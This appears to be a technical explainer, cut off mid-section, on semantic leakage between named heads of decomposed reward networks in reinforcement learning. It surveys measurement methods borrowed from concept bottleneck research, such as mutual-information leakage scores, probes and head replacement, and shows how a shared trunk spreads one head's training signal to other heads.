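# Semantic leakage between reward heads in decomposed reward networks

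## What is a decomposed reward network, and what does it mean for one head to leak into another?

A decomposed reward network is a neural network that predicts an agent's reward as a sum of several parts. Each part has its own output, or head, and a name such as "avoid the monster" or "reach the treasure". The named parts should help an engineer learn why the agent did well or badly, which a single reward number doesn't show. Semantic leakage undermines this. It occurs when one head carries signal that belongs to another head's concern, so that its name misdescribes what it computes.

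### Rewards, values and heads

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state s (a robot's joint angles, say, or the position of every piece on a board), takes an action a, and receives a number, the reward r(s, a). Over time it tries to collect as much reward as it can. In many tasks the reward has several sources, and one can write it as a sum:

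r(s, a) = r1(s, a) + r2(s, a) + ... + rK(s, a)

Some designs multiply each part of the reward by a weight, as Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) do in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*. In *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) used six parts for a two-legged walking robot: one for completing a gait, one for moving forward, one each for motor torque, pelvis height and pelvis orientation, and a penalty of 50 for falling over. They kept the six separate because very different combinations can add up to the same total. From a bad total alone, the learning algorithm can't distinguish an unnatural pose from an overworked motor.

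The state, usually with the action, passes through a stack of layers that all the outputs share, called the trunk. The trunk turns this input into a list of numbers, the features. It feeds them to K heads, each consisting of the final layer or layers that output one component, and a last step adds the components up. A head can be very small. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), which concerns reward models that score a language model's answers, each head is one list of weights that multiplies the trunk's features. In the walking robot, too, only the last layer differs between components.

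Fatemi and Tavakoli mention separate tables and separate networks as alternatives to heads on a shared trunk. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which scores research questions on several objectives, uses a frozen language model as the trunk and trains only the heads. *Graph-Operator World Models for Morphology-Parameter Generalization in Continuous Control* (2026), which models robot dynamics, gives its reward terms different inputs. A global term covers progress, height and uprightness and takes a summary of the whole robot as input. Small local terms cover contact and effort, and each takes the representation of a single body part or actuator.

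Heads come in two types that are easy to confuse. A reward head predicts the immediate component, rk(s, a). A value head predicts the expected discounted total of that component, which is rk now, plus γ times rk at the next step, plus γ² times rk at the step after, and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Value heads depend on what the agent will do next, and designs differ in the policy they assume. Huang and colleagues assume the whole agent's policy for every head, whereas the earlier Hybrid Reward Architecture let each head assume the action that was best for its own component. Fatemi and Tavakoli also take the next action from the combined value, and conclude that in their algorithm a single channel's value has no specific meaning and only the recombined total does. That seems too strict for the plain additive case, where one can still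 read such a head as the future reward of its own type under the whole agent's policy. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), the decomposed values have roughly this meaning, with each component counting only rewards of its own type.

Much of the interest in reward decomposition comes from its use in explaining an agent's choices, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists it among the field's methods. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from the Atari game Gopher, with one value head for catching gophers and another for the ground, where the player fills in holes. The gopher and ground heads give 0.882 and 0.683 for "left", and 0.486 and 0.73 for "left and fire". The agent chooses "left" because its total is higher, 1.565 to 1.216. The gopher head accounts for the whole advantage (+0.396),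 while the ground head is slightly higher for the other action (−0.047). This suggests that the agent went left to catch the gopher, but only if each head contains the value its name describes. If some of the ground's value leaks into the gopher head, the explanation is wrong even though the two heads still add up to the correct total.

### What ties a head to its name

*RD2* (Lin, Yang et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a small test world called Monster–Treasure. An agent moves on a grid with a treasure and a wandering monster. Finding the treasure gives a reward of +2 and touching the monster gives −2. If both happen in the same step, the total is 0, the same as when neither happens. The state consists of six numbers, the two coordinates each of the agent, the monster and the treasure. The true monster component depends on the positions of the agent and the monster, and the true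 treasure component depends on those of the agent and the treasure, so the agent's position matters to both. A network for this task could have two heads named "monster" and "treasure". Whether the data force each head to predict the component it is named after depends on the kind of supervision.

A head is tied most closely to its reward type when it has its own training signal. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, the agent observes the reward of each type at every step, and the walking robot's heads also get separate signals. A monster head that predicted treasure reward would then raise its own error. This constraint applies only on the training states, however. If the monster always guards the treasure during training, the monster head can track the treasure's position and still fit the collision signal well. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training physical robots, has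 one value component per reward term and uses a mask to connect each component only to the action dimensions that affect its term. The mask is meant to keep components from learning spurious correlations, which they could otherwise do despite having their own signals.

Training on the sum alone doesn't tie each head to the reward it is named for. The loss is the squared difference between the observed total and the sum of the heads, so every split with the correct sum has the same loss. Lin and colleagues list several bad splits. In the table, each pair gives the monster head's output first and the treasure head's second.

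| Split | Treasure found | Monster touched | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0, +2 | −2, 0 | −2, +2 |
| Two equal halves | +1, +1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Everything in one head | +2, 0 | −2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Half the treasure in the monster head | +1, +1 | −2, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Names swapped | +2, 0 | 0, −2 | +2, −2 |

Every row sums to +2, −2 and 0. Adding any function of the agent's position to one head and subtracting it from the other would also leave the total unchanged. Lin and colleagues add penalties to steer training away from the wasteful splits, and the discussion of independence penalties covers their results. They point out that even their criterion cannot rule out the two heads swapping roles. Someone has to inspect the trained heads and label them.

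Restricting each head's inputs can partly determine how the reward is split between heads, which the sum alone does not. *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* (2025) fits two agents' local rewards to their observed sum, with each local reward a function of its own agent's state and action only. The name "agent A's reward" then describes a function that the architecture limits to agent A's state and action, although a constant can still move from one function to the other. Restricting inputs helps less in Monster–Treasure, because both heads need the agent's position, and any function of that position can move between them.

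The third kind of supervision is human judgement, which is usual for language models because no environment provides a "helpfulness" reward. Ratings teach a head to match how raters used the word. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* models each labelled score as a hidden true score plus noise, and assumes that the noise in the overall preference label correlates positively with the noise in each attribute label. Heads that fit such labels closely will also share the raters' errors.

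Preference data, in which people only pick the better of two answers, constrain the heads even less. The standard loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so a head can add any amount that depends on the question alone without changing the loss. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), two heads share one set of features, and each learns from preferences about its own objective. The type of text correlates with the objective during training, so the features may encode the type of text as if it caused the reward.

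### Three things that go by the name of leakage

People use "leakage" for at least three different findings, and only two of them are a fault in the heads.

In the mildest form of leakage, information about another head's concern can be read from the shared trunk. This is nearly always the case and is harmless by itself. The trunk of a Monster–Treasure network has to carry the treasure's position because the treasure head needs it, so a probe (a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations) will find it there. Trunks can also hold information that no head was trained to predict. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained an image classifier only to name bird species, then fitted linear probes for attributes such as wing colour. The probes' average error was 0.093, against 0.031 to 0.034 for networks trained directly on the attributes,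 so the classifier held some of this information. Finding the treasure's position in the trunk doesn't show that the monster head uses it.

Excess dependence is the statistical dependence between two heads' outputs minus the dependence between the true components. The subtraction is needed because the true components can be related. If the monster patrols near the treasure, for example, collisions and treasure finds tend to occur together, and heads that reproduce this link are correct. If the two events are instead independent and equally frequent, the true components have a correlation of 0. The heads' outputs then have a correlation of 1 if each head outputs half the total reward, and about 0.45 if half the treasure reward moves to the monster head.

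In the remaining, causal sense, the monster head leaks if its output changes when only the treasure moves and the agent and monster stay still. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) includes a similar condition in its definition of when a human name can transfer to a machine variable. The variable must stay the same while its own factor is fixed, even if someone forcibly changes all the others. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, call a similar property locality and test it by altering features that should be irrelevant. A detector for "red fruit", for example, should not react to the background. They stress that locality, which concerns robustness to irrelevant changes, is separate from leakage, which concerns information that ends up in a prediction.

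From here on, leakage between reward heads means either excess dependence between their outputs or a response by one head to the other concern's variable. Being able to read the other concern's information from the trunk is not enough. It makes sense to count both because either one makes a head's name wrong, and each catches cases the other misses. If the monster and treasure heads are swapped, their outputs show no excess dependence, but moving the treasure changes the monster head's output. The same is true if the monster head outputs the whole reward and the treasure head outputs a constant 0. Conversely, suppose the monster head outputs the true monster component plus some function of the agent's position, and the treasure head outputs the true treasure component minus that function. Moving the treasure doesn't change the monster head's output, but as the agent moves, the added function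 pushes the two outputs in opposite directions, which shows up as excess dependence.

The test of moving one variable suits reward heads better than value heads, because the true monster value can depend on where the treasure is. An agent that runs past the monster to reach the treasure has a higher risk of collision. The test also needs a variable that can be changed in isolation, which a gridworld has but a text often lacks. Raman and colleagues note that when a concept depends on the entire input, every predictor passes the test trivially.

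### The term, and the nearest literature

"Semantic leakage" is not a settled term for reward heads. It has been used for two other problems, neither closely related to heads that share a reward. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) introduced it for language models whose text reflects unrelated content in the prompt. *Guilt by Association* (2026) uses it the same way, giving the example that a mention of someone liking koalas can shift what the model writes about another person's favourite food. In *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026), it means the recovery of an image's content from its compressed representation, which is a privacy problem.

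The closest developed literature is on concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first predict named concepts from an input and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues used ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs, to grade arthritis in knee x-rays, and 112 attributes to identify 200 bird species. Because the answer depends only on the predicted concepts, a radiologist who disagrees with a predicted bone spur can overwrite it, and the answer changes accordingly. One can train the two stages separately, with the second learning from either the true concepts or the first stage's predictions, or train both together with a weight λ that sets how much concept accuracy counts relative to accuracy on the final answer.

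The heads of a reward network correspond closely to concepts, and the sum corresponds to the second stage. Supervising each head on its own signal is like supervising the concepts, and training only on the total is like letting λ go to zero. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) combines the two designs in a reward model for language that bases its reward on concepts such as helpfulness and correctness.

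Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, separate two kinds of leakage. In interconcept leakage, which is the same as excess dependence, predicted concepts carry more information about one another than the true concepts do. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it slightly differently, comparing a predicted concept with the true value of the other one. In concepts-task leakage, a predicted concept carries more information about the final answer than the true concept does. In a synthetic example from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), the true concepts could predict the answer with 74.5% accuracy, while the predicted concepts reached 95.9%.

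Parisini and colleagues found that concepts-task leakage is generally the larger of the two kinds. Their results may not carry over to reward heads, because the learned second stage of a concept bottleneck model can use any extra detail in the concepts, while a plain sum of heads cannot.

Concept researchers also disagree about whether leakage is always a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, and proposes two conditions under which it should be benign. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues later proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that those conditions do not guarantee that correcting a concept improves the answer. A list of reward heads can be incomplete too. If a task rewards something that none of the heads is named for, and training fits only the total reward, that reward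 has to go into one of the named heads.

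## How is leakage measured, and how much has been found?

Measuring leakage requires either comparing the heads' outputs with the true reward components, or changing part of the state or network and observing how the outputs respond. The correlation between head outputs across many states does not measure leakage by itself, because the true components may also be correlated.

### Why a correlation between heads is not leakage

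The usual yardstick is mutual information. I(A, B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero only when A and B are independent, and unlike a correlation it picks up relationships that aren't straight lines. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. If A and B are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, then

I(A, B) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

Suppose the true monster and treasure components are Gaussian and have a correlation of 0.6 because the monster patrols near the treasure. Their mutual information is 0.223 nats. If the two heads' outputs have a correlation of 0.8, their mutual information is 0.511 nats, so the excess dependence is 0.288 nats. The table compares this case with four others.

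| True correlation | Head correlation | True information (nats) | Head information (nats) | Excess (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.511 | 0.288 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.223 | 0.087 | −0.136 |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0 |

Ranking networks by raw correlation can put them in the wrong order, because heads correlated at 0.6 may not leak while heads correlated at 0.3 do. A negative excess means that at least one head has learned its component badly, which is a different fault from leakage. In the last row, the true components rise and fall together while the heads move in opposite directions, but the excess is still zero because mutual information ignores sign.

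Both terms of the subtraction have to be computed from the same states. If an engineer computes the true dependence from training states, where the monster guards the treasure, and the heads' dependence from states where placement is random, the difference reflects both leakage and the change of states.

### The concepts-task and interconcept scores

Parisini and colleagues turned the subtraction into two scores for concept bottleneck models. Write c_i for the true value of concept i, ĉ_i for the model's prediction of it, y for the task label, and H for entropy, the uncertainty in a single variable. The concepts-task leakage score of concept i is

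CTL_i = max(0, I(ĉ_i, y)/H(y) − I(c_i, y)/H(y))

and the interconcept leakage score of concepts i and j is

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i, ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i, c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j)))

Dividing by entropies is meant to keep both scores between 0 and 1. Taking the maximum with zero discards negative differences, which Parisini and colleagues attribute to poor concept learning. A model's overall score is the average over concepts for CTL and over pairs of concepts for ICL. By their rule, one model leaks more than another if both of its scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about equal. The rule does not rank two models when one score is higher and the other is lower.

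For a reward network, y is the total reward. In the earlier case, half of the treasure reward moves into the monster head. If the two reward components are independent Gaussians with equal variance, the heads then have a correlation of about 0.45, which amounts to 0.112 nats of mutual information, all of it excess. The monster head's correlation with the total rises from 0.707 to 0.949, and its information about the total rises from 0.347 to 1.151 nats, an excess of 0.805. This excess is about seven times larger than the one between the heads, so an engineer who computes only the dependence between heads could easily dismiss the leakage.

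The normalisation suits reward components that take a few fixed values, such as −2 and 0, because their entropy is well defined. The entropy of a continuous component depends on its units and can be negative. A Gaussian, for example, has an entropy of about 1.42 nats if its standard deviation is 1, and about −0.88 if it is 0.1. Changing the units of a motor-torque penalty would therefore change its score, even though the mutual information stayed the same. For continuous components it is safer to report the plain difference in nats, or to bin the values first and state the bins.

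Averaging can also hide a pair of heads with high leakage. A network with six heads has 15 pairs, and if one pair scores 0.3 and the rest score zero, the average is 0.02. Parisini and colleagues also report scores for single concepts, and in one of their comparisons two models leaked about equally in one concept and very differently in others.

They estimate the information terms from the distances between neighbouring data points, a method whose bias grows with the number of dimensions. So for models that represent concepts as vectors, they compute the two scores only on the single probability that the model also predicts for each concept. Reward heads avoid this problem because they output single numbers, but applying the same subtraction to a trunk's features would bring it back.

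### Swapped heads, and signal lost along the way

Two heads that have swapped components can get a perfect score of zero on both measures, even though both are mislabeled. They show no excess dependence. If the true components have a correlation of 0.6, for example, both terms are 0.223 nats. If the components also have equal variance, each head carries the same information about the total as it should, so the concepts-task score is zero too.

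Checking each head's accuracy against its own true component catches swapped heads, but only if the components are not strongly correlated in the data. When the true components are independent, a swapped monster head has no correlation with the monster component, so the swap is obvious. At a true correlation of 0.6, the swapped head explains 36% of the variance of the component it is named after. At 0.9 it explains 81%, which could pass for a slightly noisy but correct head. The accuracy check should therefore be run on states where the monster and the treasure are far apart as often as they are close.

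Lost signal can hide leakage too. The chain rule for mutual information gives the identity

I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y) = I(ĉ, y | c) − I(c, y | ĉ)

Here I(ĉ, y | c) is the leaked information, meaning what the prediction reveals about the label once the true concept is known. I(c, y | ĉ) is the lost information, meaning what the true concept would still add once the prediction is known. The concepts-task score is the leaked information minus the lost information, so a head scores zero if it has lost as much of its own signal as it has gained from another head.

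Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate only the leaked information. They train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. Their leakage estimate is the second classifier's improvement in the average log-probability of the correct label. They tested it on synthetic data in which they controlled how much information the predicted concepts carried beyond the true ones. The tests covered 30 levels of leakage, with 500 to 10,000 examples and 50 or 200 concepts, and used three kinds of classifier. The estimate fell as the planted leakage fell in nearly every configuration, but its size and stability depended on the classifier. Some estimates were negative, although the true amount of leaked information cannot be. Gradient-boosted trees were the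 most reliable classifier. The method is therefore more reliable for ranking networks by leakage than for measuring the absolute amount.

This measure would always be zero if applied to all the heads of a reward network at once, because the true components add up to the total, and once they are known, the heads can't add any information about it. The measure therefore has to be applied to each head separately. In a network with a monster head and a treasure head, once the true monster component is known, the only uncertainty left in the total is the treasure component. Anything the monster head still reveals about the total is then treasure signal. This version does detect swapped heads, because a swapped monster head reveals the whole treasure component. Like the accuracy check, it requires the true components.

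### What the scores found in concept models

High accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models on three synthetic datasets and chose pairs with nearly the same accuracy. They then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. If the final stage relies on extra signal in the predicted concepts, its accuracy falls, because the true values lack that signal. The last column of the table shows how far the resulting accuracy falls below that of a final stage trained on the true concepts. "Soft" models output a probability for each concept, and "logit" models output the unbounded number from which a probability is computed. λ is the weight on concept accuracy in training.

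| Dataset | Models compared | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three concepts, tabular | Soft, λ = 5; logit, λ = 5 | 0.993; 0.995 | 0.990; 0.991 | 0.000; 0.301 |
| Drawings of flat shapes | Logit, λ = 5; logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.993; 0.992 | 0.965; 0.965 | 0.000; 0.139 |
| Renderings of solid objects | Soft, λ = 0.1; soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000; 1.000 | 1.000; 1.000 | 0.000; 0.674 |

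In the last pair, both models predict every concept correctly and solve the task perfectly, but one loses two thirds of its accuracy when given the true concepts. The CTL and ICL scores correctly identified the leakier model in all three pairs.

Next they trained at least 60 models on each of several datasets and computed how well each score correlated with the shortfall. The eight settings were the three synthetic datasets, each with weakly and with strongly related concepts, plus the bird images and a set of skin-lesion images. CTL's correlation with the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was statistically significant in all eight settings. ICL's correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was significant at the conventional 5% level in five. The correlation for an older score, the oracle impurity score, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82 and was significant at that level in three.

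Parisini and colleagues conclude that both of their scores systematically outperform the older one. Their results support this for CTL but are more mixed for ICL, whose correlation was slightly below that of the older score in three of the eight settings (0.68 against 0.70, 0.48 against 0.55, and 0.69 against 0.70). ICL also did worse on all three synthetic datasets when the true concepts were strongly related, falling from 0.69 to 0.51, from 0.68 to 0.48 and from 0.86 to 0.69. ICL corresponds to excess dependence between reward heads, and subtracting the true dependence matters most when the heads' concerns are strongly related. Because ICL did worse in that case, a low value there is weak evidence that leakage is low.

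### What raises the scores

Parisini and colleagues then used the scores to identify four design choices that cause leakage, each of which has a counterpart in reward networks.

Weak supervision of the concepts is one cause of leakage. Leakage fell as λ, the weight on the concept loss, rose, but it levelled off above zero. Values of about 10 or more sometimes harmed training. At these settings, only three of five runs on the tabular dataset reached 90% task accuracy, and leakage rose again on the solid objects. For reward heads, the results suggest that raising the weight on each component's own signal helps only up to a point.

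Leakage also grew when the predicted concept could carry more information than the true one. The annotated concepts are either present or absent, but a probability between 0 and 1 can carry extra information in its decimals, and a logit can carry more. Logit models kept more leakage than soft models even under strong supervision. Reward heads usually output unbounded numbers, so a monster head whose true component is always −2 or 0 can also carry a lot of extra information.

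To test the effect of incomplete concept lists, researchers deleted some concepts, for instance two of five in one synthetic dataset and 90 of 112 in the bird dataset. The deleted concepts held information needed for the task, since a classifier trained on the true values of the remaining concepts fell from essentially perfect accuracy to between 0.66 and 0.84. Models trained on the shortened lists leaked more than those trained on the full lists in 14 of 15 comparisons. In a decomposed reward network, the equivalent of a missing concept is a part of the total reward that no head is named for.

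The remaining cause is a final stage too simple for the task. Parisini and colleagues gave models a linear final stage and made the task depend on products of concepts. Leakage was higher in seven of nine comparisons, and strong supervision generally did not make up for it. Reward decomposition can have the same problem, because a sum is about as simple as a final stage can be, but it is easy to overlook because adding rewards seems natural. Suppose the treasure gives reward only when the monster is not touching the agent. The total then contains a product of a treasure term and a monster term, which no function of the treasure plus a function of the monster can reproduce. Training on the total will push the interaction into one of the heads, where it is leakage by any of the definitions above.

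### Probes

A probe for leakage can take as input another head's output or the layers below it. The oracle impurity score uses a small network for every ordered pair of concepts, trained to predict the true value of one from the model's representation of the other. A second set of networks makes the same predictions from the other concept's true value, and the score is the average difference in performance between the two sets.

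Parisini and colleagues raise two objections to the score. It depends on the random training of the probes and varies so much between repetitions that it often can't separate two models. It is also clearly positive for "hard" models, which they regard as free of leakage by construction because the concept detector is trained separately from the task and passes on only yes or no. But hard models may not be entirely free of leakage, since Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which hard concepts also leaked, although less.

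A probe can also find signal that the rest of the network hardly uses. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) trained models to sort generated pictures of fictional robots with known body parts into two types. The training pictures contained six of ten foot shapes, and the test pictures contained all ten. In a model that represents each concept as a vector, a probe trained on robots with foot shapes missing from the training pictures could tell pointed feet from flat ones with at least 99% accuracy on each of four training runs. When a probe was trained on robots with familiar feet and tested on the unseen ones, its accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%. The model's final stage made little use of the information. This supports the earlier caution about reading a trunk with a probe, and the gap between the two probes shows that the result depends heavily on the states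 used to fit them.

For reward heads, probing the single output number is more informative, because that number enters the sum. Even then, only accuracy beyond what a probe could get from the true monster component counts as leakage.

### The label-prediction gap

Another test checks whether a model's values for supposedly irrelevant concepts predict the label better than they should, which would mean they carry other information. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, sort the concepts by their true correlation with the label, weakest first. For the weakest concept, then the weakest two, and so on, they train two linear classifiers to predict the label, one from the concepts' true values and one from the model's predictions of them. They average the gaps that favour the predictions and scale the result so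 that its maximum is 1.

One study measured leakage in a standard concept bottleneck model trained on human annotations and in four models whose concept labels came from systems that match images with text. On photographs of celebrities, the task was to predict the person's annotated gender from 39 other attributes. The standard model's leakage score was 0.41, and the others scored between 0.42 and 0.99. On synthetic pictures of coloured objects, the standard model scored 0.18, although its concept predictions were almost perfect (0.99 out of 1). On bird images it scored 0.10.

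The bird results also include a practical version of the swapped-head problem. One machine-labelled model had a leakage score of only 0.01, lower than the standard model's, but its concept predictions scored 0.25, against 0.91 for the standard model. Its concepts therefore matched their names much less closely.

Debole and colleagues also note that the test uses linear classifiers, so it can miss non-linear information that one concept carries about another. They report a second measure, disentanglement, which uses a non-linear model to predict the true concepts from the predicted ones. A predicted concept scores well if it is useful for predicting only one true concept. It doesn't matter which one, so two swapped heads would get a perfect score.

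The label-prediction gap needs some adaptation for a reward network, because the total reward contains every component and so every head is relevant to it. One can instead measure how well the monster head's output predicts the true treasure component, and subtract how well the true monster component predicts that same treasure component.

### Replacing a head's output

The shortfall in Parisini and colleagues' experiments comes from replacing the model's predictions with the true values. They say that a drop in accuracy after this correction is a sure sign of leakage in an ordinary concept bottleneck model, but that leakage can be present without a drop. In Skirzyński and colleagues' tests on photographs of 25 bird species, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a model trained on human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%, but lowered that of a model with machine-made concept labels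 from 84.8% to 44.5%. Both results come from a single training run.

A control experiment replaced the model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to yes or no, which removed the extra detail without changing any answer. On the robot pictures, with concepts that an automatic system had chosen or labelled, this lowered accuracy by about as much as supplying the true concepts did, so the models had been relying on detail beyond the named concepts.

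The first procedure doesn't work if copied directly to a reward network, because overwriting every head with its true component gives the true total whatever the heads had learned. One has to overwrite a single head. If the monster head holds half of the treasure reward, replacing its output with the true monster component leaves the total short by half the treasure reward, and this error reveals the leak. The test also detects a swap, because the sum then contains the monster component twice and the treasure component not at all. It also detects a function of the agent's position that one head adds and the other subtracts. It can't separate leakage from ordinary error in the remaining head, so it works best when the original sum was accurate.

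### Input gradients and saliency maps

A gradient measures how much a head's output would change if an input changed slightly. For images, people usually display gradients as a saliency map, which highlights the influential pixels. One way to check a monster head for leakage is to look for highlights on the treasure. This check has one advantage over the dependence scores, since it needs no true components and addresses the causal sense of leakage directly.

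A gradient map can miss leakage because a gradient describes only very small changes. The true monster component is flat almost everywhere and jumps from 0 to −2 on contact, so a head that has learned this shape has a gradient near zero in most states, even with respect to the monster. If the head also responds to the treasure, but only when the agent is next to the treasure, a map drawn in any other state won't show this leakage. The test from the previous section, which moves only the treasure, doesn't have this weakness. Highlights on the agent are not evidence of leakage, because both heads need its position.

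One can also break a linear head's output down exactly into weight times activation for each trunk feature. This shows which features make up the score but not which parts of the input produced them, so a feature that mixes the monster's position with the treasure's will look like an ordinary contributor to the monster head.

### A controlled comparison from 2026

Skirzyński and colleagues also computed both of Parisini and colleagues' scores for four kinds of concept model on the robot pictures, where the true concepts are known exactly. The models used the 12 concepts, six of them foot shapes, that annotators would list after seeing the training pictures. The four were a plain concept bottleneck model, one that represents concepts as vectors, a probabilistic one that treats each concept as a Gaussian variable, and an "energy-based" one that trains concept detection and label prediction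 jointly. The last column of the table gives the change in accuracy when the model received its own rounded answers, on the robots for which the procedure intervened.

| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Change with its own rounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0% |
| Vector | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0% |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7% |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0% |

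The leakage scores come from one training run per model, so the differences could be partly due to chance. The ranking is still plausible, because the vector and probabilistic models, whose concepts can hold the most extra information, have the highest scores and lose the most performance from rounding.

The plain model's row shows a positive concepts-task score and no loss from rounding, so its outputs contain some extra information about the label that its final stage doesn't need. The energy-based model scores almost zero because it initially predicts the label from the image without using its concepts. Nothing depends on the concepts, so they don't leak. A reward network can bypass its named heads in a similar way if it has an extra unnamed head or a direct path from the trunk to the total, and a low leakage score between the named heads would then prove very little. A plain sum of reward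 heads has no such bypass.

The interconcept figures are averages over 66 pairs, so the plain model's 0.0124 could mean that every pair leaks slightly, or that one pair scores 0.82 and the others don't leak. Anyone who reports such an average for reward heads should also report the worst pair's score.

### Applying the measures to reward heads

For the attribute heads of a language model's reward model, human ratings have to stand in for the true components. Leakage is measured by comparing the correlation between two attributes in the ratings with the correlation between the two heads' outputs on the same answers. A fixed cut-off for the heads' correlation doesn't work. A correlation of 0.47 between two heads corresponds to 0.125 nats of mutual information, though it may look low enough to call them independent. All of this is excess if the ratings are uncorrelated, and none of it is if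 the ratings have the same correlation.

Noise in the ratings can make the baseline too low or too high. Suppose two attributes truly correlate at 0.6, and each rating has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of its variance reflects the real attribute. If the noise in the two ratings is independent, the ratings correlate at only 0.42. Heads that average out the noise and recover the true 0.6 then appear to leak 0.126 nats, although they are more accurate than the ratings. If the noise is shared, for example because raters score an answer they like higher on everything, the ratings correlate too strongly, and heads that copy the raters' confusion score zero. Excess dependence relative to ratings therefore measures disagreement with the raters, and a score of zero doesn't show that the heads keep the attributes apart.

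Control tasks have better baselines, since a simulator can compute each reward component exactly and an experimenter can move the treasure freely, but no control study appears to have published an excess-dependence score for named reward heads with the true dependence subtracted. The scores in this section come from concept models, mostly image classifiers, so their sizes shouldn't be applied to robots or games. A small study could fill this gap by placing the monster and treasure at random, recording the heads and the true components on the same states, and reporting each head's error against its own component, the excess dependence for every pair, the change in each head when only the other concern's object moves, and the error in the total after overwriting one head.

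Value heads would take more work, because their true components are expected future sums that depend on the agent's policy. The experimenter would have to run the policy many times from the same state and average the discounted reward of each type. With too few runs, sampling noise in those averages lowers the measured dependence between the true components and makes correct heads look leaky.

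## How does a shared trunk carry one concern's signal into another head?

Training one head also adjusts the shared trunk, which supplies features to every other head. An update made for the monster head can therefore change the treasure head's output without using any treasure label. Whether the change lasts depends on how much the trunk can represent and on which labels the heads have.

### The cross-update

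Write φ(s) for the list of features that the trunk computes from state s, and w_i for the weights of head i, so that the head outputs w_i·φ(s). Let δ_i(s) be head i's error at s, meaning its output minus its label. One gradient step on the squared error ½δ_i(s)² changes the trunk's parameters θ by

Δθ = −η δ_i(s) J(s)ᵀw_i

Here η is the step size, and J(s) is the derivative of the features with respect to the trunk's parameters, a table with one row per feature and one column per parameter. The step also changes the features at any other state s′, by about J(s′)Δθ. Head j multiplies that change by its own weights, so its output moves by

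Δr_j(s′) ≈ −η δ_i(s) w_jᵀJ(s′)J(s)ᵀw_i

The formula is approximate because J changes as the parameters move, so it is most accurate for small steps. Head i's weights change in the same step, but head j doesn't use them.

The factor η δ_i(s) scales the trunk update, so a head with a large error moves the trunk a lot and a head with no error doesn't move it. J(s)ᵀw_i is the gradient of head i's output at s with respect to the trunk parameters, and J(s′)ᵀw_j is the corresponding gradient for head j at s′. The formula multiplies η δ_i(s) by the inner product of these gradients, which is zero if the two outputs depend on different parameters, as when each head has its own trunk.

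The simplest case is a linear trunk, φ(s) = Ax, where x is the list of numbers describing the state and A is a matrix of parameters. The formula then reduces to −η δ_i (x·x′)(w_i·w_j), so the effect depends on how similar the two states are and how similar the two heads' weights are. With η = 0.1, δ_i = 1, x·x′ = 1 and w_i·w_j = 0.5, head j's output changes by −0.05. In Monster–Treasure the state consists of coordinates. If the origin is a corner of the grid, the coordinates are never negative, so x·x′ is positive for nearly every pair of states. Almost any monster update will therefore change the treasure head's output unless w_i·w_j is zero.

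Most trunks are nonlinear, and many use ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. In a trunk with one ReLU layer, the dot product of the two heads' weights includes only units that are active in both states. For example, if two units have weights (1, 1) in one head and (1, −1) in the other, the weights are orthogonal, and the cross-update is zero when both units are active in both states. If only the first unit is active in both states, the dot product is 1 and the heads affect each other.

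Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, usually look at how training head i changes head j's loss. This change is the cross-update multiplied by head j's own error, which equals −η times the inner product of the two heads' loss gradients. A negative inner product means that training head i makes head j worse, which is called interference or gradient conflict. Leakage doesn't depend on that sign. In the example above, the shift of −0.05 gives the treasure head a new error if its output was correct. If its output was too high by 1, the shift reduces the error to 0.95, but the correction came from a monster label and contains no information about the treasure.

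### Interference that passes

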